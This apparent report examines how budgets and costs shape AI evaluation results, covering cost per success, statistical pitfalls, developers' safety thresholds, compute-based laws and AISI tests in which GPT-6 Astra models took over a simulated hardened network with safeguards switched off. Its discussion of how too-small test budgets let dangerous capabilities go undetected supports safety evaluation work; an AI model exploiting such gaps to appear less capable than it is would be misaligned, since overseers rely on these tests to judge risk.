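|---|---|---|
| Score at $2 | 5% | 15% |
| Score at $30 | 35% | 27% |
| Lowest cost per success | $33 | $13 |
| Score at a tenth of human cost, if a person charges $20 | 5% | 15% |
| Score at a tenth of human cost, if a person charges $100 | 30% | 24% |
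| Smallest tested budget that reaches 15% | $10 | $2 |
| Smallest tested budget that reaches 30% | $10 | Not reached |

No single row ranks the models for every user. If attempts are independent and a checker picks out the successes, five $2 attempts with Model B succeed 56 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for one $10 attempt with Model A. But if Model B always solves the same 15 per cent of tasks and never the rest, five attempts still solve only 15 per cent. Model B's average success rate per attempt is the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each task to tell them apart.

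### Choosing a form

A score at one stated budget suits a buyer who has already decided how much to spend. METR considers such a score enough for most purposes if scores reliably level off at a fairly low budget. If the score is still rising at the limit, it is only a lower bound, and readers can't tell that from the score alone.

An evaluator can add that warning by stating how much the last doubling of the budget contributed. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the limit b as

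(s(b) − s(b/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

Their cut-off for a flat curve is one point per tenfold increase in budget, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two extra successes in that doubling add 0.4 points, so chance can decide whether a curve counts as flat.

A curve of scores across budgets serves users with different budgets and shows where one model overtakes another. It can still mislead if the budget is defined differently for each model. An agent allowed an average of $10 per task can save money on easy tasks and spend it on hard ones. A limit of $10 on each task prevents this, so the agent may score lower for the same total. Evaluators should also publish what they told the agent about its limit, since this may affect how it approaches the tasks.

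An AI's score at a fixed fraction of human cost shows how much of the work it can do at a given saving, but the measure's weakness is that it depends on an estimate of the human cost. To price human work on the NanoGPT speedrun, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours for each 1 per cent improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. At $50 an hour, the same work would cost $800. The AI's budget, if set at a tenth of human cost, would then fall from $240 to $80, which might lower its score.

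Records of falling costs usually track the smallest budget that reaches a set level of quality. That budget is undefined for a model that never reaches that level. Where the curve of quality against budget is nearly flat, as with o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a small change in the target changes the required budget a lot. For example, lowering the target for Model A from 35 to 30 per cent cuts the required budget by two-thirds.

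The target also needs a justification. Going from 95 to 99.5 per cent adds only 4.5 points but makes failures ten times rarer, which may matter far more to a user than going from 40 to 45 per cent. METR suggests that evaluators could measure reliability as −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This equals 1 at 90 per cent, 2 at 99 per cent and 3 at 99.9 per cent.

### Cost per success

An attacker who can retry after every failure cares more about the total cost than about the success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from the company's tests of a leading model. The model exploited a misused cryptographic scheme in 1.7 per cent of attempts at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. In a harder test, it had to move from one machine to another and exploit a published vulnerability. It succeeded in 4.16 per cent of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

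Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such tasks as practically solved. The successful attempts alone cost $2.87 and $7.15, because an attempt stops when it reaches its goal. An evaluator who quoted those figures would understate the cost of a success by factors of 78 and 135.

The average also doesn't show how much the cost can vary. If attempts are independent, an attacker who has spent $224 on the cryptographic task still has a 36 per cent chance of having had no success. A 90 per cent chance of success requires about 135 attempts, which cost around $510. The measure is a poor guide to attacks in which one failure alerts the defenders, since retrying may then be impossible.

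When no attempt solves a task, Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. That figure sets a rough lower limit on the cost per success. If n independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Total spending is n times the cost of an attempt, so the cost per success is probably at least a third of that total. If a task is still unsolved after $10,000, a success probably costs more than about $3,300. If the evaluator gave up after $2, the limit is only about $0.67, which is too low to be informative.

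The reported cost also depends on how evaluators combine tasks. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) calculate the cost of each problem separately and treat it as infinite if the model never solves the problem. To keep the average finite, they assume that a human expert takes over any problem the expert can solve more cheaply than the model.

Suppose every attempt costs $1, and a test has one problem that the model always solves and another that it solves once in 100 attempts. Dividing total spending by expected successes, with one attempt at each problem, gives $1.98. Averaging the expected costs of solving each problem, $1 and $100, gives $50.50. If an expert solves the harder problem for $20 instead, the average is $10.50. All three calculations are correct, but a buyer who needs both answers and budgets $1.98 for each would badly underestimate the cost.

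AISI and Irregular also measured how cost per success changes with the budget on difficult security tasks. This cost starts high because short attempts rarely succeed, then falls, then rises again as extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that evaluators find the budget where it is lowest, so they can measure capability without overspending. That budget is a good guide to what a thrifty attacker would pay, but it can be too small to show everything a model can do. For the fictional Model A, that budget is $10, but the model solves more tasks at $30.

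### From proposals to practice

In *Show Your Work* (2019), Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting results as a curve over the training budget. A team that trains 50 versions of a model and publishes the best has an advantage over a team that trains five, so they asked researchers to plot the expected best score against the number of versions trained.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the proposed estimate is biased downward because it can draw the same result twice. In the earlier example with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the estimate for the expected best of two is 0.66 instead of 0.73.

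*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) called for evaluators to control for cost when comparing agents. The paper plots accuracy against cost and notes that users can mix agents. If they randomly give half the tasks to a cheap agent and half to an expensive one, they can expect the average of the agents' accuracies at the average of their costs. An agent is a poor choice if such a mixture beats it, even if no single agent does.

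Several of the same researchers then built a leaderboard that records costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. The leaderboard marks the agents that no cheaper agent equals or beats. On a test of scientific data analysis, for example, o4-mini scored 27 per cent at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30 per cent. The team has since paused adding new models, according to Princeton University's *HAL* website.

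ARC Prize routinely reports costs. Its leaderboard plots score against cost per task and connects each model's results at different reasoning settings, which gives a rough capability curve. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize limits each run to $10,000, calculates costs from retail prices, and says when it leaves out a reasoning setting. For ARC-AGI-3, it separates results by the software the model uses to play. But it publishes only a single run, so readers can't see how much scores vary between runs.

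AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve new tasks. Evaluators can confirm that a budget is large enough only by testing with a larger one, and they would have to repeat the check for each new generation of models.

AI developers report costs for some of their results. Irregular notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the average cost of an attempt on CyberGym, a security test, and that an update to OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gives the cost per success on Irregular's challenges. According to The Decoder, Anthropic claims that Opus 5 doubled the performance of Opus 4.8 on the Frontier-Bench test at a lower cost per task. OpenAI has also published a curve, cited by METR, showing how a model's chance of solving a famous geometry problem changes as its compute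 increases.

Each of these examples covers only one test or problem. Some leaderboards now normally report a budget, but Irregular found that developers' own reports typically give success rates with little or no analysis of cost.

### Expensive successes still count

A high reported cost can make an ability easy to dismiss, but some results are valuable even if they happen only once. Mathematicians need only one proof of a theorem, and an attacker may need only one way into a network. A success that costs $10,000 may be too expensive for routine office work but cheap for proving a theorem or breaking into a network.

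Today's price may also fall quickly, as Cottier warned. Evaluators can avoid overlooking expensive abilities by reporting the highest score at any tested budget alongside results at ordinary budgets. Irregular likewise treats going from no successes to a few as important in itself, because the remaining obstacle may then be money.

### Counting the whole bill

Old prices can distort a leaderboard. Srinivasan and Menzies found in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard priced 16 runs of o3 at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while later prices were $2 and $8. Those runs therefore looked five times as expensive as they would have at the later prices.

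If evaluators publish token counts, anyone can update the cost C with the formula that Srinivasan and Menzies use:

C = (I − R − W)p_I + R·p_R + W·p_W + O·p_O.

I is the total number of input tokens, R is the number of those that the provider reads from its store of earlier text, W is the number of those that it writes to the store, and O is the number of output tokens. Each p is the matching price per token.

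Keeping these counts separate matters because agents reread so much. Suppose an agent takes in 10 million tokens, 9 million of them from the store, and the provider charges $3 per million for new input and $0.30 for stored input. The input costs $5.70, but an evaluator who overlooked the discount would report $30. In two of the leaderboard's runs, stored tokens seem to have been counted twice in the logs. One had a published cost of $489.29, which Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated as $41.76. But such large errors were rare, and the median published cost matched the recalculated one.

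Hidden reasoning and teams of agents make tokens harder to count. Srinivasan and Menzies could not recover token records for 42 runs, and in runs with several models they could not always tell which model had used the stored text. Where providers charge for hidden reasoning, evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting the bill for the whole system.

That bill should include everything the agents used. In METR's NanoGPT tests, experiments made up around 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have missed most of the spending. A developer testing an unreleased model may have no public price, and would then have to report tokens or computing operations instead.

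### Results that look better than they are

Telling a model whether each answer is right can raise its score, as the results on Humanity's Last Exam showed. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where users also have a checker, as with computer code and formal proofs. For open-ended questions, the curve without feedback is closer to what a user would get, so an evaluator can publish both curves and let readers choose the one that fits their use.

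Keeping the best of many noisy measurements can also make it look like there is progress when there is none. In METR's NanoGPT tests, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to find ways to train the model faster, but METR found no improvement when it remeasured their final programs.

If someone times an unchanged program 100 times and the times follow a normal distribution, the best time will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average. A curve of the best result so far will therefore improve even if the agent achieves nothing. Evaluators can correct for this by measuring the selected program again and using only the new measurements.

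### How much data a comparison needs

Many differences on leaderboards are too small to be reliable because the benchmarks have so few tasks. Srinivasan and Menzies took the agents that no cheaper agent equalled or beat in accuracy, and compared each with the next most expensive agent in that group. In 27 of 35 comparisons across seven benchmarks, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. On a set of 48 programming tasks, a run that cost $170.78 scored 14.6 points higher than one that cost $34.16, and even that gap could have been due to chance.

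The number of tasks limits how small a difference a comparison can detect. Only tasks on which two agents get different results help to separate them. If there are m such tasks, the probability that the same agent succeeds on all of them by chance is 2 × (1/2)^m, which first falls below 5 per cent when m is 6. In a set of 48 tasks, six tasks are 12.5 percentage points, so no smaller gap can be significant at the 5 per cent level.

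Each agent usually solves some tasks that the other does not. Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that the true gap between two agents must be about 21 points for this benchmark to detect it 80 per cent of the time. A difference that isn't significant doesn't mean that the agents are equally good. The data could show that the gap was within 10 points for only 4.8 per cent of pairs.

Evaluators should give a separate interval for the gain between two points on a capability curve, because both points come from the same attempts. Suppose 250 of 500 attempts succeed within 10 million tokens, and 40 of those take more than 1 million. The scores are 42 per cent at 1 million and 50 per cent at 10 million, each with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so their 95 per cent error bars overlap. But the 8-point gain depends only on the 40 late successes, and its standard error is about 1.2 points if the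 attempts are independent.

An interval matters even more for cost per success, which is often calculated from very few successes. Irregular's success rate of 4.16 per cent, for example, is consistent with one success in 24 attempts. If that was the result, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from 0.1 to 21 per cent, and the cost per success could be from about $190 to $38,000.

Evaluators can narrow such intervals by running more attempts, but long attempts are expensive. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free program that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's trials, it cut the planned number of attempts by 57 to 97 per cent without affecting the estimated scores. The program requires more data when the success rate seems to be below 1 per cent, because one rare success may be the most important result of a safety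 test.

AISI ran these trials on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, and acknowledges that evaluators who plan fewer attempts may save less. An evaluator who can run only five long attempts per task has few to cut.

Leaving out tasks also saves money but can distort estimates of what the full set would cost. Tasks of medium difficulty are useful for telling agents apart, but an evaluator who ran only the medium tasks in the programming test would underestimate the cost of the full set by about 20 per cent. The hardest tasks cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for the medium ones. Srinivasan and Menzies recommend estimating costs from a separate random sample of tasks.

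### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

If evaluators could predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, they could draw the upper part of a capability curve without paying for it. AISI still lists this as an open question and is developing methods. The simplest method extends the straight line that scores often follow when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic axis. For the fictional Model A, a line through the results at $2 and $10 predicts 47 per cent at $30, which is 12 points too high. If the budgets tested were all too small for any success, the line would be flat at zero and miss every success at larger budgets.

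Evaluators can test a method for predicting final scores on long attempts they have already finished. For example, they can hide everything after the first million tokens, predict the final scores, and compare them with the actual scores. A method that works for one generation of models may still fail for the next.

How attempts end puts a firmer upper bound on what a higher token limit could add. If the evaluator stopped an attempt because the model kept repeating an answer, a higher limit would not have changed the result. Only attempts that ran out of tokens could have gone on to succeed. The records of McFadyen and colleagues for attempts with feedback therefore show this bound.

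| Benchmark | Solved | Ran out of tokens | Highest possible score with a higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 13.2% | 79.0% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 5.0% | 69.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 4.2% | 53.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 0.3% | 69.0% |

A higher limit could add at most 13 points on TerminalBench and almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro. Evaluators can calculate these maximum gains from existing runs and use them to decide where to pay for longer attempts. These maximums apply only if everything else about the test stays the same. New independent attempts, or a setup that makes the model abandon an answer it keeps repeating, could still produce higher scores.

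## How safety thresholds and laws treat budgets

A buyer who sees a high score without its budget may expect too much of an AI system. In safety testing, a missing budget can lead people to underestimate the system instead. Developers test models for dangerous abilities mainly to rule them out, and if an attempt stops too early, the model may wrongly appear to lack the ability.

Testing with a very high budget can also mislead, because it may reveal an attack that only a government could afford, and governments can already hire skilled attackers. An expert would need about 20 hours to take over the network in The Last Ones, or about $2,400 of work at the hourly rate TasteVal uses for its experts. If a model needed $10 million to do the same, it would give a government little that it couldn't already buy, but if the attack cost $100, petty criminals could afford it.

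The cost of human experts is an imperfect measure of danger. Terrorists who can't recruit a virologist at any salary might spend far more on an AI system than a virologist earns. If no human team could carry out an attack, the cost of using AI can't be compared with the cost of human experts.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires extra safeguards. It describes some quality of work q, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Whether an attacker can use model m for that work depends on b*(m, q), the smallest budget at which the model reaches that quality. A threshold that specifies only q treats a $200 attack and a $20 million attack alike.

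In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the machine-learning conference ICML, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. Performance keeps rising as models reason for longer or work in teams, so a score at one budget is a poor guide to performance at a larger one. Brown wants evaluators to publish curves of performance against compute, and developers to revise their safety policies to account for realistic use of large amounts of compute.

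Developers can widen this gap themselves by selling a version of a model that reasons for longer. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle described earlier, Gemini 3 Deep Think used about 1,400 times as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro. A safety test of a model at its ordinary settings would be weak evidence of what it could do with that much larger a budget, even if the developer regards the two versions as the same model.

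### What developers' policies specify

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains how these policies work. Developers specify in advance which abilities would create an intolerable risk without safeguards, then test whether a new model has them. The results help developers decide whether to add safeguards or continue development.

A model can reach Critical, OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks, in two ways. It can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Neither criterion sets a limit on time or cost.

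Some thresholds for automated AI research mention time or cost. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), one sign of Critical self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) sets a threshold at AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a total cost comparable to the team's.

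The same system could therefore cross one company's threshold but not the other's. Suppose a system does a research team's work five times as fast but at ten times the cost. It could meet OpenAI's test of speed but would be too expensive to meet Google DeepMind's. A system that costs the same as the team but works half as fast could meet Google DeepMind's test but not OpenAI's test of speed.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the lower one if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic's automated tests couldn't rule this out for Claude Opus 4.6 because it scored too high, so the company asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could do the job, and they said it couldn't. Because the policy doesn't set a price for the work, someone who thinks the model could do the job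 for ten times the salary might answer either way. The higher threshold is based on the rate of progress, which AI would have to speed up so much that one year brought as much as two average years between 2018 and 2024.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers define their own thresholds but covers testing in more detail. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. All four documents also address elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do.

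| Document | Time limit in a threshold | Cost limit in a threshold | Resources for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Self-improvement: a fifth of the time taken in 2024 | None | Enough to approximate what the expected attacker could get from the model |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | None for automating research | Research: comparable to a human team. Cyberattacks: a tenfold cut in the resources needed | Tools and software that later systems are likely to use |
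| Anthropic, May 2025 | Research: two years of progress in one | None | Enough to extrapolate to a realistic attacker |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Developer decides | Developer decides | Enough to match likely attackers, including suitable inference compute and long or repeated runs |

None of the four documents gives the attacker's budget in dollars or tokens, so two developers could both claim to have tested for a realistic attacker even if one allowed $50 per attempt and the other $50,000. The Code comes closest to addressing this, because it says evaluators should adjust inference compute and asks developers to provide enough compute for long tests.

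Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is unusual because it is a comparison of budgets. To apply it, an evaluator has to estimate what an attack costs with and without the model. If a serious attack takes $200,000 of expert work without AI, the model crosses the threshold once an attacker can use it to do the same for $20,000. The evaluator has to include the cost of the people who still take part and of any failed attempts.

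According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often compare a new model with an older one that they already consider safe. If the new model scores lower on the relevant tests, they may conclude that it is safe too. But newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so two models can score the same at a small budget and differ greatly at a large one. The comparison is reliable only if it covers the budgets an attacker would use.

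Developers may also start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results come close to a worrying level. This saves money, but it can fail when a capability curve stays near zero before it rises. In the experiment with electrical circuits, for instance, doubling the token limit raised agents' success rate from almost zero to about half. An evaluator who had run only a few attempts at the smaller limit would probably have seen no successes and stopped.

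### Laws that count training operations

Legislators mostly decide which models to regulate by counting the arithmetic operations used in training, rather than by defining dangerous abilities directly. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

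A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a model that is at least partly trained. A poorly designed or hurried test also can't lower the compute count. But the count, like a capability claim without a budget, leaves out the compute that users spend when they run the model.

Toby Ord examined this gap in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. If spending more on inference can make a model more capable, a model below the legal limit might do what legislators expected only from models above it. Developers could also use expensive inference to produce high-quality training data, train a better model on it, and repeat the process.

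Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested these arguments in August 2026 as a fellow at MIRI, whose technical governance team has proposed an international treaty with much lower limits. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and oversight for those above 10^22. The estimate mentioned earlier, that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference compute, comes from Ruiloba Portilla's work. The example given for it implies a smaller increase. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is a factor of 14, close to the factor of 15 in Jones's Hex experiments.

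At either factor, extra inference could close a small gap in training compute at an affordable price. If an attempt with a model trained with 10^26 operations costs $10, matching it with a model trained with 10^25 would cost between $140 and $250. Large gaps would be harder to close. Ord worried that extra inference might make a model trained with 10^24 operations as capable as one trained with 10^27, but that would take about 3,000 times the inference compute at a factor of 14 for each tenfold gap, and about 16,000 times at a factor of 25.

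The plateaus that Ruiloba Portilla found may make the larger substitution of inference compute for training compute impossible at any token budget. Models with more training also scored higher at every token budget and gained more per token on harder benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that training limits remain workable but should account for the gains from inference.

The evidence on Ord's second argument is less reassuring. Developers increasingly train small models on far more text than would be ideal if only training compute mattered, because small models take less compute to run. Generating training data with them therefore takes less compute too. Public data doesn't show whether developers are repeatedly training new models on such output, though Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for it are in place. European Commission guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic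 training data, which closes part of this gap in the EU.

These laws face a separate problem because training has become more efficient. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes a further statement that many models used "considerably less", and notes that the totals include reinforcement learning. California's definition of a frontier model therefore excludes these models, even those that advanced the frontier.

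Anthropic regards this as a reason to change the law. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a limit of 10^26 FLOPs may miss capable models. He added that relying on this limit had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a limit of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is more efficient.

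The disclosure also worries supporters of international agreements. backslashN points out that some proposals rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If dangerous models need less compute than expected, developers could train them on smaller clusters that nobody monitors. A commenter replied that the statement covers only most Claude models, so the strongest may still have exceeded 10^26 operations. MIRI's proposed treaty also leaves more margin for error, since its limit is a hundred times lower than California's. But if the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in just over four years.

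AI developers are discussing other ways to decide when to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss would reflect gains in training efficiency that a count of operations misses. Pachocki suggested that each company commit not to cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, who was responding to Pachocki, sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their ability to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss also does not restrict how much inference compute people can use with the finished model.

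### A hardened network for $168

A test published by the UK's AISI in December 2026 shows how quickly an attack can go from impossible to cheap. The test used Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network so far. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones, a small simulated network with a deliberate route for the attacker, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

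Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median time and cost of a run for the two successful models.

| Model | Median time | Median cost | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 | about $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 | about $11 |

The last column is the median cost divided by the median time. The two models cost about the same per hour, so the newer one was cheaper because it finished sooner. For this task at least, one generation of progress made the same success faster and cheaper, consistent with the assumption.

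Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successes in 12 runs. If the runs are independent, the success rate is at least 78 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half the runs would have failed if AISI had stopped each one at 50 million, the limit it has used for other cyber tasks. The median time was about three times the five hours in the headline.

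The cost of $168 also depends on the conditions of the test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. Zorz lists several ways in which the network was easier to attack than a real one:

- It ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
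- AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in security, which didn't work well in the simulation.
- The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. But AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The test therefore establishes neither the cost of an attack on a real company nor an upper limit on what the models can do.

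Before AISI published these results, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it had stepped up tests of its safeguards and security. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so. AISI describes the later Zero Energy results as a sign that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April 2026.

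The results fit the second part of OpenAI's definition best, because the models had only a goal and did original security research to reach it. The results are weaker evidence for the first part, which concerns many real systems. Since the definition has no limit on cost, the rating would have been the same if each success had cost $168,000 instead of $168. But cost affects how widely the attack could spread. With $10 million, an attacker could pay for about 59 successful runs at the higher cost, or nearly 60,000 at the lower one.

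### Testing at a realistic attacker's budget

Developers and regulators could choose the budget for a safety test in three main ways. The most direct is to decide who might misuse the model, estimate how much they could spend, and test at that budget. Anthropic's policy and the EU Code both lean towards this approach. It ties the test to a specific threat and avoids counting a model as dangerous because of an attack nobody would pay for.

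The result depends heavily on which attacker the evaluator assumes. A lone criminal might have $1,000 to spend and a state $10 million. An attacker who steals a model's weights (the numbers set by training) would pay for hardware instead of paying the developer's retail prices. A group's skilled staff could rescue an attempt that has gone wrong, so the group might succeed with fewer tokens than the model would need alone.

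Ruling out a danger also costs far more than exploiting it. Suppose an attacker can afford k independent attempts, and the evaluator wants to be 95 per cent sure that the attacker has less than a 10 per cent chance of any success. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.105/k. To show this, the evaluator needs about 3/(0.105/k), or 28k, attempts that all fail, so it must spend about 28 times as much as the attacker. Testing a single type of attack would therefore cost $280,000 if the attacker has $10,000, and $280 million if the attacker is a state with $10 million.

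Evaluators can lessen this problem by measuring partial progress. AISI plots how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones each model completes against the number of tokens it has used. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. A test that recorded only complete attacks would not have shown how far Opus 4.6 got.

### Projecting to a larger budget

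If the attacker's budget is too large to test, an evaluator can run cheaper attempts and extrapolate. Suppose a model succeeds on 20 per cent of tasks at $10,000 per attempt, and the evaluator wants to know what a state could do with $10 million, which is about ten doublings more. If each doubling adds 3.4 percentage points, as it did on AISI's cyber tasks between 10 million and 50 million tokens, the projected score is 54 per cent. It would be 30 per cent if each doubling added 1 point, and 80 per cent if each added 6.

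The projection covers a much wider range of budgets than most tests do, and it would be too high if performance plateaued anywhere in that range. It could also be too low, since some tasks become possible only above a certain budget. Even if the projected average were accurate, the evaluator wouldn't know from it whether the model could now do the most dangerous task.

Another limit is that evaluators can't extrapolate from success rates when a model has no successes, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. Its results on easier tasks were more informative. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 to 17 per cent of the easy, medium and hard challenges in FrontierCyber, a test that uses real software and hardware. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium and 39 per cent of the hard. Neither model solved any in the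 highest category, Elite.

Trends across model generations have also been hard to project. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then surpassed the earlier projections.

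### Adding a margin for falling prices

A model may stay in use for months or years after its safety test, and an attack that was too expensive for criminals can become affordable in that time. To add a margin for this, the evaluator multiplies the attacker's budget by f^t and tests the model at that larger budget, where f is the factor by which prices fall each year and t is the number of years the test has to remain valid.

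If an attacker has $10,000 and a test has to last six months, the thirteenfold yearly fall in costs that Roodman and Bye measured implies a test budget of about $36,000. The budget would be $22,000 with a fivefold fall and $87,000 with a 75-fold fall, their estimate for results that have only just become possible. The choice of rate matters less when tests are more frequent.

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It set its warning levels to leave room for a sixfold increase. The EU Code asks developers for a safety margin to cover improvements made after testing and abilities the tests may have missed.

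The main objection to a margin based on prices is that it covers only falling prices, while better supporting software can also reduce the number of tokens an attack takes or make a new kind of attack possible. A large margin can also require strict safeguards for a model that no likely attacker could afford to misuse before a cheaper successor replaced it. If a model has failed at every tested budget, there is no price for a successful attack to project downwards.

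The size of the margin should also depend on whether the developer can still control the model after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retest it when prices fall, then add safeguards or withdraw it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, so its test has to remain valid for as long as people might use the model. If prices fall thirteenfold each year, a three-year margin multiplies the attacker's budget by about 2,200.
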